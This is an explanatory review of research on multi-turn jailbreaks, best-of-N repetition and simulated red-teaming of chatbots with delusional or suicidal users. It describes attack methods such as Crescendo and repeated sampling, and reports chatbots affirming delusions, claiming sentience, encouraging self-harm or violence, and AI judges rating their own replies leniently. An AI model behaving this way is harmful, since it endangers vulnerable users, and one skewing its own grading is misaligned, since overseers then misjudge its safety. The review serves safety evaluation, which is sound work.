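Chatbots choose their words with some randomness, so they may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. Repeating a request can therefore succeed even if the safeguards haven't weakened. If each attempt independently has a 5 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of twenty succeeds is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64 percent. So if an attack works in 5 percent of single messages and 64 percent of twenty-message conversations, the extra attempts alone may explain the difference.

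Nguyen and colleagues tested the effect of repetition alone. They sent Llama 2 each of 50 harmful requests in its original wording and collected 100 replies per request, using the default randomness setting of a popular program for running such models. With one reply per request, none of the requests succeeded. With 100, every request succeeded according to a judge based only on the absence of refusal phrases, and 50 percent succeeded according to a stricter judge.

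Some of the replies were incoherent or unrelated to the request. More attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. A judge that wrongly flags 1 percent of safe replies has a 63 percent chance of flagging at least one of 100 safe replies.

Several published gaps between single-turn and multi-turn attack success rates are no larger than repetition would produce. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports 86 percent success in five turns against 35 percent in one and concludes that extended interaction wears down a model's defences. Five independent tries at 35 percent would succeed at least once 88 percent of the time. In the study by Bullwinkel and colleagues, automated Crescendo attacks succeeded 54.2 percent of the time against a model with an added defence called circuit breakers. In earlier tests, that defence had held a range of single-turn attacks to 3.8 percent. The Crescendo attacker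 could use up to ten turns and ten retries, and twenty tries at 3.8 percent would succeed at least once 54 percent of the time. This match is partly a coincidence, because the single-turn attacks were different ones and the early messages in a Crescendo conversation do not ask for anything harmful. Still, the gap between 3.8 and 54.2 percent is not by itself evidence that conversation weakened the defence.

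The formula assumes that every request is equally hard, but some are harder than others. Suppose half of the requests succeed 10 percent of the time and the other half never succeed. The average is again 5 percent, but twenty tries now succeed on only 44 percent of requests, because repetition doesn't help with requests that never succeed. If 35 percent of *AutoAdv*'s requests always worked and the rest never did, five tries would still succeed on only 35 percent. Actual repetition would give a result between 35 and 88 percent, and finding it would require running the repeated single messages.

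Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, account for this variation by treating each request's success chance p as a draw from a Beta distribution, a flexible curve over the values from 0 to 1. For one request, the chance that N tries all fail is (1 − p)^N, which shrinks exponentially as N grows. Averaged over a Beta distribution, that chance shrinks only in proportion to N^(−α) when N is large, and α is smaller when more requests have a success chance near zero. Repeated tries therefore succeed quickly on easy requests and slowly on the rest. This model lets them estimate the risk from very many tries after measuring only a few.

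Power laws like this one appear when researchers repeat independent attempts. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) found one in the success of repeated tries at harmful requests, and *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) points to the same pattern in models that make many attempts at mathematical problems. Many-shot jailbreaking also follows a power law, even though its added examples act on a single reply, so a power law alone doesn't prove a particular mechanism. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against combining single-try, many-try and multi-turn success rates into one measure of a model's robustness.

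The decline that Salmani and Lewis measured is harder to explain by repetition alone. They report the share of safe replies at each position in the conversation, and that share would stay constant if each try were independent. But repetition could still explain the decline if a chatbot never returns to refusing after its first concession. The share of safe replies would then fall steadily even if the chance of a first concession were small and the same at every reply.

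This version does not fit their numbers well. With a constant risk of 2.3 percent per reply, the average rate would fall from 96 percent at the first reply to 30 percent at the 51st, but it would still be about 85 percent at the sixth, where they found 49 percent. Still assuming no recovery, the risk would have to be about 12 percent per reply at first and 1 percent later to match their results. One explanation is that safeguards fail quickly in some conversations and are much more resistant in the rest, which is the kind of variation Feng and colleagues model.

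*TAF-MED* allows a similar check because it sent every model the same follow-up messages, whatever the model answered. If the second reply were only another try, it should fail no more often in conversations that began safely than first replies did overall, and probably less often, because the easiest failures would already have dropped out. It failed twice as often, so repetition alone does not explain the result, although the new wording of the request may explain it as well as the conversation history does. Models differed widely, with 24 percent of the conversations that began safely later failing for Grok 4.3 and 96 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a sample checked by two physicians, the judge's labels matched theirs in 94 percent of cases.

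A chatbot can seem to weaken under repeated pressure even if its risk of giving in is the same in every round. In *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), researchers let GPT-4o reach a correct medical decision, then repeated the same pressure for ten rounds without adding any information. Plain disagreement changed the decision in 22.7 percent of cases, usually only briefly. The first change typically came in rounds four to six, which the paper takes as a sign that pressure gradually weakens the decision. But if the risk were constant and added up to 22.7 percent over ten rounds, the first change would come at round 5.3 on average. Pressure that named a specific wrong answer had a more lasting effect and led to the lowest final accuracy, 84.1 percent, so what the user said mattered as well as how often.

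### Comparing the same request with and without a history

Researchers could separate the effect of conversation history from the effect of repeated attempts by collecting the same number of replies in every condition, scoring them with the same judge, and comparing the failure rate per reply.

| What the model receives | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|
| The harmful request alone, in many new conversations | how far repetition goes by itself |
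| The last message of a successful conversation, alone | how much its wording contributes |
| The request after harmless talk of the same length | how much length contributes |
| The user's messages, with neutral text in place of the chatbot's replies | what the model's own concessions add |
| The whole conversation | the combined effect |

Several studies have run parts of this design, with mixed results. In *David vs. Goliath* (2026), researchers trained one model to make another AI agent break its rules, using either a single message or up to three turns. The peak success rate during training was 73.1 percent with a single message and 77.4 percent with up to three turns, and the attacking model ended up using short messages in both cases. *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2025) found that whether multi-turn testing produced more failures than single-turn testing depended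 on the task and the model. Later turns always revealed some new failures, though, so developers have a reason to run such tests even when the overall failure rate doesn't rise.

Other results suggest that the conversation history itself helps attacks succeed. *MultiBreak* (2026) found that attacks succeeded more often in multi-turn conversations than in single messages with the same harmful aims, and that success rose with the number of turns. In *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (2026), researchers removed the earlier dialogue from a multi-turn attack on Llama-3-8B, and the model kept returning to its default of refusing. If the attack had worked only by giving the model many chances to comply, it should have worked about as well without that dialogue.

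Jordan ran the best-controlled test so far, ending every conversation with the same request and changing only what came before it. Nine commercial models received 60 questions that each asked for a negative judgement about a class of institution, which models often decline to give. In one condition, the model first refused a more extreme version of the question. In August 2026, this raised the share of milder questions that Claude Opus 5 answered from 29 percent in a new conversation to 66 percent, and lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's share from 25 percent to 2 percent.

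When the earlier exchange was instead a harmless factual question that the model had answered, all nine models complied less than in a new conversation, by an average of 18 points. The test questions were also far from dangerous. For requests that the models had refused in public safety tests, most of which asked for something usable such as instructions or code, the earlier refusal did not significantly increase any model's compliance.

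Wei and colleagues took multi-turn attacks that had succeeded, deleted the earliest user messages, and replayed the rest in a new conversation with fresh replies from the model. On average, about half of the user's messages were enough to reach the same result. For two-message attacks, the last message alone was enough more than half the time. Much of the history was unnecessary once the user had found the right messages, though the user may have needed it to find them. The measure is biased towards short histories because it records the shortest version that works, and each length the researchers tried gave the attack another chance to succeed.

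They also found that after a failed attempt, an attacker could persuade a model more easily by continuing from a shortened conversation history than from the complete one, perhaps because the complete history included the failed messages.

Jordan's conversations have two user messages, and those that Wei and colleagues replayed have at most five. Salmani and Lewis saw safety fall to 15 percent in conversations that were about ten times as long and had none of these controls.

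## Long conversations with users who hold delusional beliefs

Users with delusional beliefs can weaken a chatbot's safeguards without trying to. Unlike people who attempt a jailbreak, they often want nothing that the chatbot should withhold. They share a belief, the chatbot agrees, and its agreement becomes part of the context for the next reply. Many messages later, the chatbot may support an idea that it would have questioned in a new conversation.

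Psychiatrists define a delusion as a fixed belief that persists despite conflicting evidence. The press calls cases that involve chatbots "AI psychosis", but *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) points out that this is not a recognised diagnosis and that nobody has yet established a causal link. Some of the lawsuits against OpenAI allege such a link. In *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) prefer the term "AI-associated delusions", because the reported cases typically lack the hallucinations and disordered thinking of a psychotic illness. Some, but not all, of the people affected had a psychiatric history.

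### How agreement accumulates

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree, comes partly from training chatbots on people's ratings of their replies. This training pushes the models towards agreement, sometimes at the expense of the truth, according to research reviewed in *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026). The tendency can reinforce itself in a long conversation.

*AI Psychosis* (2026) paraphrases a conversation in which a user described a figure called Mira to GPT-5. At the fifth turn, the chatbot wrote that she felt "like someone who's been real all along". By the fourteenth, it claimed to share the user's feeling, and at the seventeenth it wrote that the experience felt "deeply, unmistakably real".

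Users can also mislead themselves by treating each agreement from the chatbot as new evidence. Suppose someone thinks there is a 1 percent chance that a neighbour is spying on them, and believes that the chatbot agrees with true claims 80 percent of the time and with false ones 40 percent of the time. Each agreement doubles the odds, and after ten the person is 91 percent sure. If the chatbot actually agrees with everything, the ten replies gave no information about the neighbour.

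Chandra and colleagues studied such "delusional spiralling" with a mathematical model. According to *Can AI Chatbots Make You Delusional?* in IBTimes UK, they found that sycophancy can cause it even in rational users who know about the bias. In the example above, a user who knew the chatbot was too agreeable but underestimated by how much would still become surer of the false belief, though more slowly. Such a model can show that spiralling is possible, but not how often it happens.

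Accepting a user's assumptions seems to matter more here than praise, the most visible form of sycophancy. Nicholls and colleagues scored the two separately. Praise was low in all five chatbots they tested and absent from several of the most harmful replies. In some of the worst cases, the chatbot answered as if the user's belief were true without ever stating that the user was right. Clinicians who treat psychosis try to avoid this by acknowledging a patient's distress without endorsing the belief behind it.

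### Chat logs from 19 users

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) is the main source of evidence from real conversations. It analyses the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbot use, which contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but the average was 82, so a minority of very long ones must contain many of the messages. Most of the chats (81 percent) were with GPT-4o. A language model labelled the messages for 28 kinds of behaviour, and its labels matched those of human raters in 78 percent of a sample.

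Most of the chatbots' messages in the logs were sycophantic, though the paper gives the share as over 70 percent in one place and over 80 percent in another. The chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2 percent of their messages. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express romantic interest within the next three messages.

The chatbots' crisis responses were unreliable. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or referred users to help in 56.4 percent of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9 percent. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbots discouraged violence in 16.7 percent of cases and encouraged it in 33.3 percent, according to the paper's chart of these replies. The paper's text gives 17 percent for encouragement, probably because the two figures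 were mixed up.

The study by Moore and colleagues can't show how many chatbot users develop delusions, and they don't claim that the sample is representative. Everyone in the study had reported harm or had family who did. Many came from a support group, and journalists referred others. The researchers also left out logs without signs of delusion. The study had no comparison group either. More than a third of the chatbots' messages restated the user's words in an approving summary, which counts as sycophancy, but chatbots may do this just as often with people who come to no harm.

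When either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation tended to last more than twice as long. Moore and colleagues suggest that safeguards against romantic replies from the chatbot may weaken over many turns, or that the replies keep users talking. But people who are already attached to a chatbot will also write to it for longer, and researchers can't use the logs to tell these explanations apart.

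A follow-up study gives an idea of how much selection can raise the rates. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) chose 589 passages from 18 users' logs because they contained harmful behaviour, then had various models write a new reply to each user message. The original chatbots had shown delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a false belief or claiming to be sentient, in 86.2 percent of their replies. GPT-4o, which had written most of the originals, did so in 50.3 percent of its new ones. Some of the drop is expected, because the passages were chosen for containing harmful replies. Some may come from the system prompts, saved memories and model versions in the original chats, which the replay could not reproduce.

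### The same distress with and without a delusion

Researchers who write the conversations themselves avoid this kind of selection. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), an early benchmark of this type, simulates users whose delusions grow over about a dozen turns. It scores how far the chatbot confirms the delusion, how far it enables harm, and whether it directs the user to help. Many of the models confirmed delusions.

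The conversations varied widely. In one, the chatbot declined to be the user's soulmate, noticed a veiled reference to self-harm, and kept offering help with increasing urgency as the delusion grew. In another scenario, the user asked how to found a cult while claiming to plan a commune or retreat. All the models did badly, and one gave clear instructions even as the questions escalated. As in the simulated crises described earlier, the chatbots handled indirect signs of danger worse than plain ones.

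In June 2026, Aquilina and colleagues separated delusion from distress in a test of chatbots, because a benchmark in which every user has both cannot show which one a chatbot handles badly. They developed 30 fictional characters from 40 reported cases, and a language model played each character in two matched versions of a 16-turn conversation. In both versions, the user's distress rose on the same schedule, from none to thoughts of self-harm, suicide or violence. In one version, the user also held a delusion, for example that the AI was sentient or that they had a spiritual mission. The researchers generated 4,200 conversations with six models.

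The control isolates the effect of the delusional framing on safety, because the two versions have the same character, opening, number of turns and planned level of distress. The match is close but not exact, since the simulated user reacts to the chatbot and the two conversations drift apart after the opening. Both versions are equally long, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of length. Varying how long the user stayed at each level of distress made no difference on average.

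In the distress-only conversations, all six models confirmed delusional content in fewer than 6 percent of turns. When the user had a delusion, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 stayed below 5 percent, but Llama-3.3-70B confirmed delusional content in 41 percent of turns and three smaller open models did so in 53 to 61 percent. The delusion's effect on crisis responses varied by model. In the final phase, OLMo-3-7B referred the user to help at least once in 66 percent of the distress-only conversations but in 22 percent of the delusional ones. Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.5 and Llama-3.3-70B intervened more often when the user was delusional.

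The weaker models detected the distress but failed to act on it. When Aquilina and colleagues had them rate it before replying, they rated it as at least moderate in 88 percent or more of the last four turns, with or without a delusion. Similarly, the models in the experiments by Goel and colleagues gained little from being told what kind of risk a post contained.

Aquilina and colleagues also counted how many turns in a row a model went along with the user's premises. Longer runs were associated with slightly more interventions in distress-only conversations (a correlation of +0.26) but with fewer in delusional ones (−0.44). They hypothesize that each unchallenged premise adds to a "narrative debt" that makes it harder to intervene later, which would explain how harm can build up without any pressure from the user. However, models that readily accept premises may also be ones that rarely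 offer help, without one causing the other.

Simple prompting fixes worked only in part. Making the model assess the user's distress before replying reduced harmful replies in ordinary conversations, but not when the user was delusional. Making it check for delusions, with guidance on how to respond, led it to confirm fewer of them, but the check was unreliable, and OLMo-3-7B missed 80 percent of the delusional turns. Making the model summarise the conversation first lowered the odds of an intervention by 39 percent, possibly because the summary repeats the delusion. This is a reason for caution about chat applications that replace old messages with summaries, although this test added the summary to the conversation rather than replacing messages with it.

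### One history, five chatbots

Nicholls and colleagues, at the City University of New York and King's College London, varied the amount of conversation history instead. In September 2025, a researcher played "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man, in a conversation with GPT-5 in the ordinary ChatGPT application. Over 116 turns, or about 30,000 tokens, Lee came to believe that reality is a computer simulation and that he could edit it. The chatbot took the name "Anima", claimed to be becoming conscious and helped him keep a log of evidence.

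The researchers then sent twelve test messages to five models. They sent the messages with no earlier conversation, with the first 50 turns or with all 116. In one message Lee wanted to stop his psychiatric medication, and in another he declared his love. The models received the earlier replies as if they had written them. Human raters scored each answer from 0 to 3 on several behaviours without knowing which model had produced it.

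The Risk score averages the ratings for accepting the delusion, adding to it, advising the user on how to act on it and making misleading claims about AI. The Safety score averages the ratings for challenging the belief, showing concern, referring the user to outside help and calming the conversation down.

| Model | Average Risk | Average Safety | Effect of a longer history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 | no clear change; Risk was already 1.65 with no history |
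| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 | Risk rose from 0.90 to 2.08 |
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 0.37 | Risk rose from 0.77 to 2.12, and Safety fell from 0.71 to 0.15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 | Safety rose from 1.96 to 2.79 at 50 turns, then fell to 2.47 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 | Safety rose from 1.71 to 2.71 at 50 turns, then levelled off |

The same conversation history therefore made two models clearly worse and two others safer. Earlier work, including the SIM-VAIL audit, had found that risk tends to grow as such conversations continue. Nicholls and colleagues know of no earlier study in which a longer conversation made models safer.

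GPT-4o's answers to a question about its consciousness closely followed the decline, from denying that it had emotions or consciousness with no history to calling itself "an emergent mind" after 116 turns. Gemini failed less obviously, by accepting the delusion while trying to prevent harm. For example, it urged Lee to stay on his medication so that he could keep cataloguing faults in the simulation. Such an argument stops working once the user decides that the chatbot has misunderstood the simulation.

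Grok's replies were dangerous from the first message, so its safeguards had little room to weaken. Its answers seemed to depend on whether a message resembled fiction. With no conversation history, it answered a declaration of love by saying it had no emotions. When the researchers added the name Anima and some shared discoveries to that message, it declared its love in return.

Each score in the study is based on only about a dozen test messages, with one reply to each, and the raters knew how much history a model had received. The later turns were also more extreme than the earlier ones, so length and content increased together, and the study did not test 116 turns of harmless talk for comparison. Nicholls and colleagues think the harm requires both a delusional story and enough of it to take hold, but their design cannot confirm this.

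*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) criticises the study for testing only five models and for adapting the conversation to the chatbot instead of following a fixed script. It also objects that the user's delusion was not about the AI. That seems only partly right, because Lee's beliefs came to include a conscious AI partner, and several of the test messages are directly about the chatbot.

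### Persona drift

Nicholls and colleagues attribute the weaker models' decline to a change of role. Language models learn from text in which many kinds of people and characters speak, and developers then train them to play one character, a helpful assistant. A long conversation can lead the model to play a different character, such as Anima. Researchers call this movement away from the assistant character persona drift, and they can track it in the model's internal activity.

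In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu and colleagues recorded several models' activations, the numbers that make up their internal activity, while the models answered questions either as the ordinary assistant or in another role. They subtracted the average for the other roles from the average for the assistant to get a direction called the assistant axis. The further a model's activations lie along this direction, the more its internal state resembles the assistant's.

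The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes an example in which Llama 3.3 70B talked with a simulated user in emotional distress. The model's measured persona moved away from that of an assistant over the conversation, and the model eventually encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts. The user had not asked it to play a role.

Lu and colleagues' remedy, activation capping, sets a minimum for the position on the axis. If h is the list of activations at one layer of the model, v the axis scaled to length one and τ the minimum, capping replaces h with

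h + max(0, τ − h·v) × v

The term h·v is the model's current position along the axis. If τ is 4 and the position is 6, capping changes nothing. If the position has fallen to 1.5, capping moves the activations 2.5 units back along the axis and changes nothing else about them. The researchers set τ at the 25th percentile of positions across 912,000 samples, which is close to the average for ordinary assistant replies. They had to cap several layers at once to get a useful effect, and the best range in Qwen3-32B was layers 46 to 53.

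In the Llama example, capping reduced the harm, and the textbook reports that it substantially reduces drift into harmful behaviour more generally. However, *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) found that thresholds set with English text do not transfer to other languages. Capping would alter ordinary replies in a language where the model's normal position is below the English minimum. Where the normal position is well above that minimum, the model could drift a long way before capping had any effect. Capping also requires access to a model's internal activity, so outsiders can't use it on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

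Capping can only keep a model near its usual character, which may not be the safest way to respond to a particular user. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were safer after 50 turns with Lee than at the first message.

### History as evidence

A single message often doesn't show whether someone is ill. When Lee opened a conversation by asking for experiments to test whether reality is a simulation, GPT-5.2 rejected the idea but suggested some tests of perception. His question could have been philosophical. After 50 turns, the model refused the same request and explained that his interpretations were becoming fixed in a way that could put him at risk. In another reply, it quoted his much earlier statement that the chatbot was the only part of reality he was still certain of, and treated it as a warning sign.

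The earlier conversation contained evidence that called for a more careful answer. GPT-4o had the same evidence in its context but treated it as a story to continue. The models in the experiment by Liu and colleagues also had all of a user's disclosures in their context and often failed to combine them, so access to the history is not enough to ensure a careful answer.

Claude Opus 4.5 often used the conversation history to correct itself. It would interrupt the story, give up the name Anima, admit that its earlier replies had fed the delusion and ask Lee to contact someone he knew. GPT-5.2 also apologised for not having stepped in sooner. Nicholls and colleagues argue that such an admission lets a chatbot change course without the user feeling betrayed, but they did not test this with real users. Claude also became warmer as the history grew, which might make a user more willing to accept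 help or more dependent on the chatbot.

A test with single messages would have missed much of the danger in GPT-4o and underrated the safety of GPT-5.2. The model version also mattered, since GPT-5 wrote the harmful half of the original conversation in September 2025 and GPT-5.2, released that December, resisted it. In 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety*, Luke Nicholls argued that this progress is evidence that better safeguards are technically feasible and that AI companies should have to meet a higher standard.

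It is less clear whether the gain lasts. Claude's Safety score was lower after 116 turns than after 50, and a few of its late replies accepted parts of the delusion to argue against a dangerous plan. *DelusionEval* tested much longer conversations by adding up to several hundred earlier messages to passages from the real logs. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the rate at which models failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0 to 41.1 percent with 350 extra messages. The two rates may not cover the same conversations, because only long ones have 350 earlier messages to add.

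In the same study, Moore and colleagues estimated the effect of conversation length while accounting for how often the chatbot's earlier replies already showed each behaviour. Every 100 extra messages raised delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points and expressions of attachment to the user by about 6, and lowered attempts to discourage harm by about 4 percentage points. The effects on sycophancy and on helping with harm were too small to distinguish from zero. This is some of the best evidence that a longer history weakens safeguards even without pressure from the user. However, the estimates don't account for changes in the user's messages.

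The two studies do not necessarily conflict. Nicholls and colleagues saw the main gain between no history and 50 turns, whereas the passages in *DelusionEval* already contained up to 20 messages before the researchers added more. A model might become more careful once it has enough evidence of a delusion, then lose some of that care over hundreds more messages. Testing this would require following one model from the first message through at least several hundred.

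The choice of model mattered more than 100 extra messages. On the replayed passages, GPT-5.4 showed delusional behaviour in 15.6 percent of its replies, about 35 percentage points less than GPT-4o. But newer models were not better on every measure. Claude Haiku 4.5 expressed attachment to the user in 13.6 percent of its replies, while the newer and larger Opus 4.7 did so in 27.0 percent.

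## How red teams simulate extended conversations with vulnerable users

The chat logs of delusional users come from 19 people, and Lee is a single character. To cover more kinds of people, researchers have a language model play the vulnerable user, because provoking failures with real patients would be unethical. In this form of red teaming, the simulated patient seeks approval, comfort or company, whereas the persistent attackers in earlier experiments pursued a harmful answer.

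### One audit from profile to score

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine chatbots with a system called SIM-VAIL. Nature Medicine published the study on 7 August 2026, according to *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns* (Becker's Behavioral Health).

Each simulated user has a psychological vulnerability and an intent, meaning what the person wants from the chatbot. The five vulnerabilities are depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and insecure attachment, which involves fear of abandonment and a constant search for reassurance. The six intents are:

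- to have a belief confirmed;
- to get permission for, or help with, a risky action;
- to get reassurance that makes it easier to avoid something frightening;
- to become close to the chatbot and depend on it;
- to play down symptoms;
- to glorify suffering or an extreme state of mind.

Pairing every vulnerability with every intent gives 30 profiles. One combines mania with a risky action. Three psychiatrists on the team developed its description of a confident, impatient person who is short of sleep and wants approval for a drastic decision. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 receives this description as its system prompt, along with instructions to stay in character and steer the chatbot towards a safety failure. Claude must not ask directly for step-by-step instructions for self-harm, violence or crime, so an openly forbidden request can't explain a harmful reply.

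Sonnet 4.5 writes the opening message, then writes each later message in response to the chatbot's last reply. The conversation stops after ten exchanges (a message and its reply), or sooner if Sonnet 4.5 classifies the chatbot's behavior as a clinically relevant failure. Because replies vary, the researchers ran each of the 30 profiles three times with each of the nine chatbots. This produced 810 conversations, with 6,329 exchanges in total and a median of eight per conversation.

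A judge then scores the chatbot's behaviour from 1 to 10 on 39 dimensions. The researchers analysed 13 that concern mental health, including confirming harmful beliefs, inviting dependence and mishandling self-harm. Sonnet 4.5 scored each exchange, and the larger Claude Opus 4.5 scored each whole conversation. Most of the results use the broadest dimension, "concerning behavior".

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average score, 1.02, followed by GPT-5 with 3.02, and Grok 4 had the highest. All nine chatbots had successors by the time the paper appeared. Scores were highest for simulated users with psychosis or mania and lowest for those with OCD. The researchers also simulated a healthy adult with the same six intents, and the chatbots scored significantly lower. Requests for approval or closeness therefore do not explain the results on their own; the users' vulnerability also mattered.

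### How risk moved during the conversations

Concerning behaviour increased as conversations went on. It rose most steeply with mania and psychosis, and it rose earlier when the user wanted to depend on the chatbot or glorify an experience. Weilnhammer and colleagues used clustering to sort the conversations into four groups: low risk throughout, gradual escalation, early escalation that persisted, and recovery after a rise. These groups overlap a good deal. The best grouping scored 0.32 on a measure of separation that runs from −1 to 1.

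The judge scored each exchange without seeing the earlier ones, so a bad beginning can't have biased it toward higher scores later. Some conversations stopped early, but continuing them to ten exchanges changed little. However, the simulated user adapts to each reply and tries to make the chatbot fail, so the pressure and content escalated as the conversations got longer.

Two further experiments separated some of these factors. The researchers found the first reply in each conversation that scored 7 or more, about 500 in all. In one experiment, they rewrote the user's preceding message to be calmer and had the chatbot answer again. Its new reply was much safer than a fresh reply to the original message. In the other, they kept the user's message, replaced the chatbot's bad reply with a safer one, and let both sides continue. The chatbot's later replies scored 0.41 points lower on average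 than in the unaltered conversation, and the difference did not fade significantly over five exchanges.

A bad reply therefore made later replies worse, as *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* found for ordinary tasks. The effect was small on a ten-point scale. Part of it may have come from the simulated user, who also read the safer reply and could respond more calmly.

### Who decides that a reply is unsafe

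To check the judge's scores for single exchanges, 27 doctors rated 375 exchanges without knowing which chatbot had replied. The judge's ratings correlated with a doctor's at 0.49, where 1 would be perfect agreement, compared with 0.41 between two doctors. The judge agreed with doctors at least as well as they agreed with each other, but neither correlation is high. At 0.49, two sets of ratings share about a quarter of their variation. Most of the doctors did not state a specialty, and none of those who did was a psychiatrist.

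Agreement was better for whole conversations. Weilnhammer, a psychiatrist, scored 270 of them, and his agreement with the judge was 0.73 on a scale where 1 is perfect. He had also helped design the profiles, so his check was not independent. Scores from a second judge, GPT-5.2, correlated at 0.91 with those from Opus 4.5, though the two language models may agree so closely partly because they miss the same things.

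When four of the tested chatbots acted as judges, they gave their own replies lower risk scores than other judges did. This bias may have helped Sonnet 4.5, which was rated safest in an audit where it also played the user and scored the exchanges. When the researchers repeated Sonnet 4.5's audit with GPT-5 as both user and judge, its score rose from 1.02 to 1.9. That is still below the next-best chatbot's 3.02, but the other chatbots' scores came from the original audit, so they aren't fully comparable.

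Clinicians agree more when the questions are narrower. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026), in *VERA-MH*, describe an audit for suicide risk that staff of the company Spring Health developed with clinicians. The judge answers up to 35 questions, mostly yes or no, and each answer determines the next question. The answers become ratings on five points:

- whether the chatbot detects a possible risk;
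- whether it asks about the risk to confirm it;
- whether it guides the user to human care;
- whether it talks supportively;
- whether it is clear about the limits of an AI.

Clinicians using this chart agreed with each other at 0.77, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement between clinicians and the language-model judge was at least as high. The chart also shows which question a chatbot failed. But the judge rates each conversation only once on each point, so VERA-MH can't show whether a chatbot failed at its second reply or its twentieth.

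### Measuring the time to the first failure

*The Slow Drift of Support* (Cheng, Kang and colleagues, 2026) focuses on when chatbots' safeguards weaken. The researchers used GPT-5.2 to write profiles of 50 virtual patients, play the patients and judge the chatbots' replies. Each patient talked with three chatbots for up to 20 exchanges. In one version, the patient followed a fixed plan that started with everyday worries. In the other, the patient adapted to each reply and pushed further on points where the chatbot had become less firm.

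The judge stopped the conversation at the first breach of a boundary. Breaches included approving of self-harm, supporting harmful beliefs, giving absolute reassurance ("You will definitely be fine"), acting as the person's therapist, and suggesting an exclusive bond. Absolute reassurance accounted for about half of all breaches. It is a clinical problem because people with panic disorder or OCD can get caught in a cycle of seeking certainty, but it is far less serious than giving someone a suicide method, so the breach rates are not comparable with the failure rates in developers' tests.

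With the fixed plan, the chatbots breached a boundary in 87.3 percent of conversations, after an average of 9.21 exchanges. With the adaptive patient, they did so in 88 percent, after an average of 4.64. These averages leave out the conversations that stayed safe, which can make a chatbot look worse than it is. Grok-3 breached least often with the fixed plan, yet its average breach came earliest. Counting each conversation without a breach as 20 exchanges changes how the chatbots rank.

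| Chatbot (fixed plan) | Conversations with a breach | Average exchange of the breach | Average if unbroken conversations count as 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 98% | 9.14 | 9.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86% | 9.77 | 11.2 |
| Grok-3 | 78% | 8.69 | 11.2 |

The paper's title suggests that chatbots' boundaries wear down slowly, but they may instead fail when the virtual patient escalates, and the patient profiles set that timing. One virtual patient, a barista, spends the first six exchanges on customers, tips and her roommates. If a chatbot crosses a boundary at exchange nine because the patient first asks for a promise then, the result reflects the timing in the patient's profile as well as how long the chatbot can maintain its boundaries.

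The adaptive version supports this reading, since it produced almost the same share of breaches in half the time. A constant risk of about 10 percent per exchange would also lead to breaches in 88 percent of conversations within 20 exchanges, with the average breach at about the seventh. Breaches came later than that with the fixed plan and earlier with the adaptive patient, so the timing depended heavily on how soon the patient applied pressure. Because Cheng and colleagues stopped at the first breach, they could not observe recovery, which Weilnhammer and colleagues saw in some conversations.

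### Whether simulated users resemble real ones

In early versions of VERA-MH, the simulated users wrote several grammatically perfect paragraphs at a time, put their state of mind between asterisks and thanked the chatbot profusely. Belli and colleagues rewrote the instructions to get shorter messages in the persona's own style. They also told the simulated users to leave if they no longer expected useful answers, and many then ended the conversation in apparent frustration. Real people do this too, but when simulated users leave early, the test can't cover the later part of the conversation.

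The doctors who checked SIM-VAIL rated its simulated users' messages 4.15 out of 5 for realism on average and called only 1 percent of the exchanges clearly artificial. But they saw one message and one reply at a time, so their ratings do not show whether a real person would have kept going in the same way for ten exchanges. Belli and colleagues point out that nobody has settled what simulated chats should resemble. Clinicians know talk therapy best, and people tend to write to chatbots much more directly than they speak to a therapist.

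A simulated user who states distress plainly makes the chatbot's task too easy, because people at risk often don't do this. In Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026), Grin Lord, head of the company Mpathic, says that people mostly show risk through subtle behaviour over time, which clinicians would notice.

For its August 2026 evaluation, Transluce, a non-profit in San Francisco, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between dozens of models and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and measured 14 behaviours. According to Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk*, OpenAI and Anthropic scanned their users' chats over a set period and sent Transluce anonymised patterns, but not the conversations themselves. Transluce used the patterns to make its simulated users more like real ones.

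Newer models were far less likely than older ones to encourage suicide explicitly or reinforce delusions. But most still helped with farewell notes or fiction about suicide when the user's distress should have been apparent. The same reply often urged the person to seek support and supplied the material, so a judge that looks only for a helpline number would pass it. Axios does not report how long the conversations were or how often each model failed, so its account is better evidence of the kinds of failure than of the effect of conversation length. The companies also chose how to search their chats, so the simulation would omit any type of conversation their search missed.

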